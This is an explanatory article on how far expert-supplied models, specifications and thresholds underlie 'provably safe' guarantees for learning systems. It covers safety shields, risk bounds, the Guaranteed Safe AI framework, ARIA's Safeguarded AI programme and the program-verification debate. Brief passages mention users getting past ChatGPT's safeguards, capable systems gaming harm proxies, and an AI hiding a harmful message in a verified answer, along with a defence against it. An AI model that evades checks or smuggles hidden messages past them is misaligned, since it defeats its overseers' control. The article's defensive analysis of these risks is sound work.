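# How much expert judgement lies behind claimed safety guarantees for learning systems

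## What a safety guarantee says and what it takes for granted

A learning system is a computer program that works out how to behave from data or from trial and error, instead of following instructions that a person wrote in full. This means nobody can tell from reading the code whether it will behave safely. Researchers in control engineering, computer science and AI safety have therefore looked for ways to show, by proof or calculation, that a system will stay within stated limits. Such a result is a safety guarantee, and papers that report one often call the system "provably safe", "verified" or "certified".

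Every result of this kind depends on conditions. Someone has to describe the system's surroundings mathematically, decide what counts as harm, and set the numerical limits of what is acceptable. The proof is mathematically valid either way, but it applies to the real system only where those choices fit reality. Researchers disagree about how much of the safety comes from the choices and how much from the algorithm or the proof.

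### A drone under a ceiling

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated quadrotor drone to fly a vertical loop under a height limit of 3 metres, although the top of the loop was at 3.5 metres. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earn more. The reward favoured staying close to the path, which encouraged the program to exceed the limit. To prevent this, the method adds a layer between the program and the motors. At every step, the layer simulates a backup manoeuvre that would return the drone to steady flight. If the program's command would make that manoeuvre impossible, the layer alters the command by as little as possible to prevent this. In 10,000 test flights, the drone never rose above 3 metres.

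The theorem behind this result covers any behaviour the learner might produce, but it depends on substantial conditions. The designer must know the drone's equations of motion, and those equations must contain no randomness. An engineer must certify a small region around steady flight and a controller that keeps the drone inside it. Each flight must start from a state in which the backup manoeuvre works, and the controller must update its commands fast enough. Harm means only rising above 3 metres, so a drone that hit a wall at 2 metres would still satisfy the theorem. When Yun and colleagues added two side walls to the definition of harm, they redesigned the certified region and retrained the drone.

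They also removed the final layer from the fully trained drone, which cut the share of safe flights from 100% to 0%. Attaching the layer to a policy that had trained without it restored 100% safety, but tracking was 41–45% worse. Most of the safety in this case therefore comes from the layer, and so from the equations, the ceiling and the certified region that people supplied. Learning widened the area that the guarantee covers, though the guarantee still needed those inputs. With a backup manoeuvre it had learned, the drone could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a manoeuvre that the researchers had worked out by hand.

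### The vocabulary of guarantees

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states a system can be in, the actions it can take, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. In a Markov decision process, the rule for the next state is the world model. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A *threshold* is a number or level at which somebody judges a result safe or unsafe, or at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

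Two specifications can sound alike but permit very different behaviour. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. One limits the average number of steps that a system spends in unsafe states, and another limits the probability that it ever enters one. The strictest require safety at every step with probability 1. Suppose a robot stays out of a danger zone in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 50 steps inside it in the remaining run. It averages half a step in the zone per run, which meets a limit of one step. But its probability of entering the zone is 1%, so it fails a limit of 0.1% and also fails the strictest constraints. Stricter constraints usually reduce performance, and Wachi and colleagues leave the choice to whoever knows how much safety the application needs.

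A *shield*, or safety filter, is a component that blocks or replaces a learner's action when a model predicts the action could lead to harm. The drone's final layer is one. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes another, for a robot arm that works next to a person. The learner picks a new target for the arm about five times a second. The shield checks 250 times a second whether the arm could stop completely before the person could come within its reach, and brakes the arm if not. In simulation, an unshielded arm had dangerous collisions in about 20% of runs and the shielded arm had none. The proof assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second (a figure from a machine-safety standard), that sensors locate the person within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned path exactly.

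The guarantee also depends on what counts as dangerous. Thumm and Althoff count a collision as safe if the arm has already stopped, and about 10% of runs ended with the simulated person walking into a stationary arm. A later framework that builds on this kind of shield, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), permits contact with a moving arm as long as the contact energy stays below pain and injury limits. A moving arm that brushes gently against someone's sleeve is therefore unsafe under the older definition but safe under the newer one. Both definitions are defensible, and the choice between them was a human judgement.

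A *guarantee* is a claim that a system will stay within stated limits, derived by proof or calculation and true only if its assumptions hold. An *assumption* is a condition that must be true of the real system or its surroundings for the guarantee to apply. *Expert input* is a wider category that covers any model, specification, parameter or threshold supplied by a person rather than derived by the algorithm. The speed limit on human joints is an assumption because it would be false if a person moved faster, whereas the 3-metre ceiling is a specification, which can be badly chosen but cannot be false.

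### From the model to the machine

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) draws on a survey of 104 papers to explain how proofs relate to real cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. It separates two claims that the phrase "provably safe" tends to merge. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model and the material used in the design, such as training data or a trained network. A theorem can establish it without reference to any particular machine. An operational guarantee is a property of a real system in a real environment, and observation can disprove it.

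Assumptions connect the two. Let m be the model, x the design material, w the real system and e its environment, and let u stand for all four together. Write Ĝ for the abstract guarantee, G for the operational one, A for the assumptions, and read ⊨ as "satisfies". The relationship is then:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

For the drone, m is the set of equations of motion, x includes the learned backup manoeuvre, w would be a physical quadrotor, and e would include wind, a draining battery and everything else the equations omit. In simulation the programmer writes both the model and the world and can make them match. That isn't possible with a physical drone, so the guarantee depends on whether A holds.

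The assumption of "no distribution shift" spans all four parts. It states that the data a system receives in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data engineers used to build and calibrate it. Some runtime monitors have a guarantee about their error rate that holds only while this assumption is true. Li and colleagues require that an assumption could turn out to be true or false, so they excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict.

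If the assumptions fail, the operational guarantee loses its support, but the machine may still behave well. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit, valid with high probability, on how far a policy can overstep its safety constraint during training. They used a practical version of the algorithm to train a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles, then transferred the policies from simulation to hardware. They report that the experiments used fewer trial runs per update than the theorem requires and step sizes outside its range, and that they have no tight figures for the estimation errors on which the limit depends. They also found the theoretical guarantee loose compared with the safety they observed. The case for trusting these robots rests mainly on their performance in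 tests, while the theorem gives a reason for the algorithm's design.

### How doubt about the assumptions limits the total

If assumptions can fail, the probability in a theorem is not the probability of harm. A short calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Let H mean that harm occurs during some period of use, and let A mean that all the assumptions hold during that period. Harm occurs either with the assumptions true or with at least one of them false, so:

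P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

The theorem supplies a figure for P(H | A), the probability of harm if the assumptions hold. It supplies nothing for P(H | not A), which could be as high as 1. P(A) cannot exceed 1 either. Putting 1 in both places gives an upper bound:

P(H) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A)

The total risk is at most the risk when the assumptions hold plus the probability that they fail. Suppose a theorem limits the probability of harm to one in a million if its assumptions hold, and the engineers are 95% confident that they do. The total risk is then at most 5.0001%. If the theorem's limit were a thousand times lower, the bound would still be about 5%.

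| Risk if the assumptions hold | Confidence in the assumptions | Upper bound on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 95% | 5.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 95% | 5.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 0.0002% |

The more assumptions a proof needs, the less confident we can be that all of them hold. If it needs five independent assumptions, each held with 99% confidence, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is false. These confidence levels are expert judgements, which the theorem does not provide.

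The bound is an upper limit, and the actual risk may be lower because many failed assumptions do no harm. For example, a person may move faster than assumed, at 2.1 metres per second, but on the far side of the room. If only one failure in a hundred led to harm, the total risk in the first row would be about 0.05%, which is a hundred times lower than the bound but still 500 times higher than the figure in the theorem. Anyone who claims a risk below the bound needs evidence from outside the proof about what happens when the assumptions fail.

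*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) makes a related argument about catastrophic risk. It starts from the same equation, with A standing for the soundness of a whole scientific argument, and derives a lower bound on total risk, P(H | not A) × P(not A), whereas the bound above is an upper one. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed report leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published estimate. The paper considers a flaw rate of one in a thousand optimistic. It cites a statistical analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals get.

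Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Their clearest case of a bad model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model of the reactions left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the device yielded 15. A machine-checked proof protects well against errors of calculation but not against this kind of omission.

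When a stated probability is extremely low, almost any revision raises it. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt could as easily lower the estimate for ordinary risks, but there the correction is small (their illustration is a change from 10% to 10.001%). They also argue that adding a second argument, independent of the first, reduces the chance that everything fails together. This is their answer to the objection that no argument could ever be good enough because some doubt always remains. For learning systems, this favours adding a second safeguard that relies on different assumptions over proving a stronger theorem that relies on the same ones.

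### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Where mistakes can be fatal, a system cannot drop the assumptions behind the bound and safely learn about its world from data alone. Suppose two worlds agree on everything a learner has observed so far, but an action it has never tried is harmless and perhaps very useful in one world and fatal in the other. Because the learner has the same data in both worlds, it will try the action with the same probability in both, whatever procedure it follows. If that probability is above zero, the learner cannot guarantee safety in the world where the action is fatal. If it is zero, the learner avoids this danger in both worlds, but it never finds out which one it is in and loses whatever the action had to offer.

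Even a learner that avoids all untried actions needs someone to tell it that at least one course of action is safe, because at the start it has tried nothing. Doing nothing is also untried, and it can be unsafe, as when a drone cuts its motors in mid-air and falls.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that for an agent that learns only by trying things, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a theorem using two such worlds. In each round their agent either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a risky action. They assume that the reward for committing is smooth, meaning that when the situation changes by a given distance, the reward changes by at most L times that distance. They place every situation at distance T from the one familiar case, where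 T is also the number of rounds. In the good world committing always earns 1, so an agent that never commits forgoes T in total. In the bad world committing earns 1 − LT, so a single attempt loses LT − 1. Whichever policy the agent follows, its worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to T. Both worlds satisfy the smoothness assumption, which supports safe learning near familiar cases, as Liaw and Plaut also prove, but is too weak to help far from them.

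Liaw and Plaut sort earlier theoretical ways around the problem by the assumption each one uses. Some researchers give the learner the exact safety constraint in advance. Others give it a fallback action that satisfies the constraint with a known margin. The most common approach may be to let the learner ask a mentor, who supplies the missing knowledge. Plaut and colleagues show that a mentor is not sufficient in general, because in the worst case the learner must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. They obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations and that the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn.

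The necessary knowledge may not need to be extensive. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) states that undesirable situations in high-risk environments cannot be avoided without "a certain amount" of prior knowledge, a phrase that leaves the amount open. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, remark that "a tiny bit of prior knowledge about tigers" can be enough to tell which of two options is safer.

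To assess a guarantee, a reader therefore needs to know how much expert input it contains, who supplied it, and whether anyone can check it. The answers differ widely even among the examples above. Anyone can read the 3-metre ceiling and dispute it. The limit of 2 metres per second comes from a published standard, and a factory could compare it with how fast its own workers move. The smoothness constant L is much harder to verify, because observations can show that a chosen value is too small, but no finite set of them can show that it is large enough.

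## The view that stated assumptions make a guarantee worth having

Supporters of conditional guarantees agree that a proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions hold. They value such a proof partly because people can read and dispute its assumptions, such as the drone's 3-metre ceiling. Assumptions that engineers leave implicit in training data or test procedures are much harder to challenge.

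*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this view into a general framework. Its 17 authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want safety-critical AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone cannot show this, because testers may miss the inputs that cause failure. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release.

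Tests also depend on assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only in similar conditions. If other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars, the figure may no longer apply.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The framework has three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a *verifier*, which checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The appendix of the paper puts this formally. Let π be the system's policy and m the world model. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability of harm over a year. The verifier V calculates that number, or a range that contains it. The system qualifies if the result lies within a set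 of acceptable values, here called R:

V(π, m) ⊆ R

Suppose a society accepts an annual risk of at most one in a million. A verifier that returns a range from zero to one in two million shows that the system qualifies. If the verifier can only narrow the risk to between zero and one in a thousand, the system fails, even if its true risk is tiny.

People are responsible for getting m, ψ and R right, although they may use AI to help write them. Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally settle how much risk is acceptable. Nobody has to understand π, which is learned and can be a large, opaque neural network. In use, the verifier would have to approve each of the AI's outputs before it could affect the world. The shields on the drone and the robot arm are small examples of this arrangement.

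### What people supply at each level

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They do not consider feasibility in this ranking, and some of the highest levels may be unachievable for most systems.

| Level | World model | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design | Data and design choices, with no stated assumptions |
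| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Training data and a design for the simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test against models of their own | The comparison models and a pass mark |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that experts have fully audited | The audit, and sometimes the models |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws and the conditions in which they hold |
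| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Only the specification |

Engineers can write a model by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to give the clearest understanding of the assumptions. They think a fully hand-written model of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem may be impossible, so machine learning would have to build much of it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models in a form suited to formal analysis, and cites methods that measure the error such a model introduces. One system can also combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it.

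| Level | Safety specification | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Judgements of its behaviour |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | The wording |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The rules |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks that link human concepts to physical states | The logic and the material for learning the concepts |
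| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The audit of every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | The rules, with far more work than at level 3 |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | A complete account of human wants |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, for example to keep a robot from colliding with anything. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy for harm can work in normal use but fail when a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for systems that plan well.

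| Level | Verifier | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | Nothing |
| 1–3 | Tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2 and randomly varied at level 3 | The tests or templates, and the pass marks |
| 4–5 | Automated search for failures, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states | A search tool and a definition of failure |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | The same, plus a decision about when to stop |
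| 8 | A search with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered | A decision about how much uncovered space to tolerate |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero in the model | A trustworthy proof checker |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow | Their own check of the proof |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for a strong guarantee. They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that nobody could have found or read unaided.

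More rigour can require more expert input. A proof checker can replace much of the human judgement about test results, but a more comprehensive specification takes more judgement to write. An expert audit also distinguishes a level 3 world model from a level 2 one. The framework's supporters want the system to include human judgement in a form that other people can inspect.

### A model can be true without being exact

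Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* against critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubt that anyone can model the real world well enough. Ammann mainly replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the temperature.

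A *sound over-approximation* is a model that includes every behaviour that can occur, and possibly some that cannot. Suppose a learning controller heats a tank that must stay below 50°C. Predicting the tank's temperature exactly would require knowing the room temperature, the amount of liquid and the condition of the heater. An engineer can instead assume that the tank warms by between 0 and 2 degrees per minute while the heater is on. If the tank starts at 40°C, four minutes of heating cannot take it above 48°C, whatever the actual rate within that range.

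A more precise model could be less safe. Suppose another engineer assumes that the tank warms by exactly 1.2 degrees per minute. That model allows eight minutes of heating and predicts a final temperature of 49.6°C. If the tank actually warms by 1.5 degrees per minute, it reaches 52°C. The first engineer's model would have allowed only four minutes, and the tank would have reached 46°C.

A more cautious upper rate of 5 degrees per minute would make the model more likely to be sound, but it would allow only one minute of heating. Experts also supply the upper rate, and they can be wrong. If the tank can warm by 3 degrees per minute when half empty, four minutes of heating could take it to 52°C despite the proof.

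The same approach works for probabilities. If the evidence shows only that a valve sticks on between 0.1% and 0.5% of days, the model can include every probability in that range, and the verifier must show that the system is safe enough for all of them. The framework's formal definition therefore allows a world model to return a set of probability distributions for each state and action.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way, by listing a range of possible behaviour and requiring the system to be safe under all of it. Thumm and Althoff did this with the robot arm. Their proof covers every movement the person could make within the speed limit and contains no prediction of where the person will go.

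In Ammann's most ambitious example, the guarantee is that a virus cannot infect people. Ammann argues that it would be enough to model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a cell, it cannot infect anyone. The model would not have to predict how often a particular patient will cough, which would take an impossible amount of data and computation. A machine that made only DNA that passed this test could not make some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the wider screening system built on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

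Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, described a simpler specification in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would make nothing else. Ammann's machine would need a sound model of how viruses enter cells, but Omohundro's would need no biology because the board would already have made every biological judgement. The proof about the machine could be equally strong in both cases, although Omohundro's relies far more on the experts who write the list.

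Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

### Monitors, fallback controllers and short horizons

Even a cautious model can be wrong, so the framework's supporters add a *run-time monitor*, which compares what happens while the system is running with what the model allows. If the tank warms by 2.5 degrees in a minute, that is evidence that the model is false, and control passes to a simpler and more cautious fallback controller. Switching everything off is not always safe, since a moving car still needs a driver. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the fallback controller has fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so it can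 remain reliable in some situations where the main system's assumptions have failed.

A fallback also makes the proof easier. Suppose the tank can warm by at most 1 more degree after its heater is switched off. Any temperature below 49°C is then recoverable, because switching off the heater will keep the tank below 50°C. A supervisor can check the tank every minute, letting the learner continue if the temperature is below 47°C and switching the heater off otherwise. Another minute of heating adds at most 2 degrees, so a tank below 47°C will still be below 49°C at the next check. The tank then stays below 50°C as long as the assumptions hold, and nobody has to verify what the learner will do more than a minute ahead. Engineers call this a *black-box simplex architecture*, and the drone's safety layer works in much the same way.

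Ammann uses this design to answer the objection that guarantees over short periods are of little use. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for how doubt about a model grows over time. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world for all n steps with probability at least:

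(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. A hundred successive periods with 99% safety also give about 37%, so dividing a long period into short ones helps only if the model is checked against new observations between periods and operation stops if they don't match. Even with these checks, people still have to estimate ε.

Monitors and fallbacks also depend on assumptions. The monitor must detect the problem in time, and the fallback must still work afterwards. If the heater in the tank jams on, neither the learner nor the backup can turn it off. But a fallback usually requires fewer assumptions than a learned controller, and engineers can test a simple off-switch more thoroughly.

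Ammann describes a different safeguard against an AI system hiding a harmful message in an answer that passes verification. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where a problem has many correct answers, the proof could instead limit how much information the AI's choice among them can carry.

### The argument that every method has assumptions

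Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world may be too complex to model. They point out that any plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". A company that trusts its tests assumes that they resemble real use. If it writes that assumption down, a regulator can ask for evidence. Developers in some other safety-critical industries already have to state the assumptions behind their risk calculations, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to do the same.

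Ammann contrasts the guaranteed safe AI framework with Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Anyone can read the list, but it is unclear how the words affect what the model does. The framework's verifier instead checks the system's outputs against the specification itself.

Written specifications could also help organisations that do not trust each other. If two countries agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, each could check a proof that the other had complied instead of taking its word, perhaps without seeing its commercial secrets. Both would still need confidence that the proof described the actual machines, which Ammann hopes tamper-resistant hardware could provide. Costs might also fall, because developers could reuse a world model and specification for later AI systems.

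Dalrymple and colleagues make two stronger claims. The first is that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is plausible if "ensure" means to establish in advance with high confidence. A system could still be safe even if nobody could show it, and tests could still provide useful evidence.

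The second claim is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would need to predict the world well. But people may be unable to read or verify a model inside a neural network. The paper acknowledges a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where human behaviour is involved, and proposes using the ranges of behaviour described above to keep the model readable.

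Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a historical precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. This supports the idea that models can greatly improve safety without being perfect. AI is a harder case because people and other AI systems may search for weaknesses in its safeguards.

Other researchers consider the approach worth pursuing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda, but notes that formally reliable world models "remain challenging to construct". Ammann defends serious investment in the approach alongside other methods, without predicting that it will succeed.

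### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, divided the work into three areas: building a language for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, using advanced AI to help experts write the models, and applying the results.

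In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for proposals invited bids for a single £18m grant for the machine-learning work. ARIA cancelled the competition that autumn. In a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that successive AI models had exceeded expectations, and that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. Dalrymple had already thought ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the bidders. The agency said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged" and decided to expand the mathematical tools.

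In the first half of 2026, ARIA also cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical applications. These projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA wrote on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". That hypothesis concerned the market for AI, not whether the proofs would work. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can easily use equally powerful AI without one. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

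In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gave two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore moved the £18m to the tools and made society's resilience to AI-related threats the programme's main goal, beginning with cybersecurity.

Neither reason for the change concerns a failed proof or an unsound world model, so the change does not refute the framework. But the programme will now produce less evidence about the framework's hardest task, modelling complicated physical and social systems soundly. Some of that work continues, as ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists soundly over-approximating a wide range of fields as the theory teams' goal, and the first round of application projects will run to completion. One application team interviewed more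 than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain professionals while building its mathematical models of the industry, which gives an idea of how much expert knowledge a world model can require.

Cybersecurity is a more favourable place to start. ARIA argues in its *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals that people can, in principle, describe every way in which code on a computer might respond to messages from a network. It excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical signals from the hardware. By its estimate, the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even a perfect guarantee against them would leave most of that cost in place.

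The call offers £20m for three to six teams that will build and verify security software, and for a separate "red team" that will attack it. Each eight-week cycle consists of six weeks of building, one of attacks and one of review. ARIA says it needs the red team because a specification may be incomplete, the builders may overlook a realistic attack, and components assumed to work in the proof may fail. ARIA planned to notify the first applicants at the end of July 2026 and promised on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months".

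### Where trust concentrates as proof scales up

Ammann's revised thesis is that as people verify more and larger systems, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The *trusted base* of a proof is everything the proof relies on but does not prove, including the specification, the program that checks the proof and the hardware.

Suppose an AI writes 100,000 lines of code along with a proof that the code meets a ten-page specification. A small checking program can then confirm that the code meets the specification, so nobody has to trust the AI or examine the code to know that it does. ARIA's call summarises this as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". But the check does not establish whether the specification describes what people need or whether the assumptions about the hardware are true. As the proof settles other questions, these two account for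 a larger share of the remaining doubt. Better proofs therefore cannot lower the previous section's bound on total risk below the probability that an assumption is false.

In one of ARIA's sample projects, a team would verify the software that decides which devices may connect to each other over a private network built with WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections. The proof would show that only authorised devices can connect, including after someone replaces a key or withdraws a device's access. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities does so correctly. If an attacker obtained a genuine identity by fraud, the software could admit the attacker without violating its specification.

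ARIA will judge the teams partly on how clearly they state such assumptions, and it requires them to publish their specifications and proofs. The wider programme also funds tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a few people can review the work of many AI agents. Ammann wants AI to help write the specifications too. The agents' reliability then matters again, because no proof checker can detect a specification that misstates what people want. The thesis therefore lists the reliability and alignment of future AI systems among its open questions.

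Some of the remaining choices are political. A specification for an electricity grid must state an acceptable risk of blackouts, and mathematics cannot determine what that risk should be. ARIA is funding research on how the people affected could deliberate about such limits and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

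## The view that a guarantee moves the problem into its assumptions

Critics of conditional guarantees argue that a proof leaves the hardest questions open and restates them as assumptions. They rarely claim that the proofs contain errors. Someone still has to establish that the world model fits the world and that the specification captures the harm people fear, and the critics think this is most of the original problem. Computer scientists and philosophers had much the same argument about ordinary software decades earlier.

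### The dispute over program verification

Program verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 1969 Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, wrote that people could in principle deduce every property of a program, and every consequence of running it, from its text.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it and use it in other work, and find errors along the way. In their view, nobody would do this for a verification, which in their imagined example runs to 20,000 lines for a 300-line program. They also thought no automatic verifier would ever pass a real program of any size.

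That prediction was wrong. Engineers have since verified a working operating-system kernel, seL4, and a small program can check the proofs that people would not read. Two of their other arguments have lasted better. People's requirements are informal, so the step from requirement to specification must be informal too, and no proof can cover it. Also, a match between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people derived the two independently, but in practice programmers who find a mismatch change one to fit the other. Independence matters more now that a single AI system can write the code, the specification and the proof, because one misunderstanding could affect all three.

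De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove the features that would limit the damage if it did. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling errors, reasoning that verified programs should not produce any. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI avoid this mistake when they add monitors and fallback controllers. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He thought it made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions because of a few red herrings. He objected even more to its framing of the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

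*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers assessing the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. A proof that the program met its specification would probably not have helped, because the designers would have based both on the same model, which left out the moon.

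Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Even a simple specification can miss what its author wants. Suppose a program must split a number into two factors, and the specification requires only that their product equal the original number. Given 14, a verified program may answer 1 and 14. If the author rules out 1, the program may answer −1 and −14. Smith accepted that trying to prove a program correct often exposes such mistakes, because it forces people to state their model in full. But there was no theory of how a model relates to the world, and a simulation also runs inside a model, so it could not fill the gap.

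The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, so people can predict its behaviour only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

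Ten verification researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They called Fetzer's target a straw man, because their field had never promised an absolute guarantee about physical machines, and said the same argument would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that the target was Hoare's position, and that people could go on verifying programs as long as they did not believe that doing so guaranteed performance. By then the two sides disagreed less about what a proof shows than about who had claimed more. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later took a position close to Smith's, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that nearly all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. A retrospective column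 in CACM, which had published much of the dispute, calls Hoare's hope of mathematical certainty "idealized" but holds that verification can still justify great confidence, though its benefits must justify its cost.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

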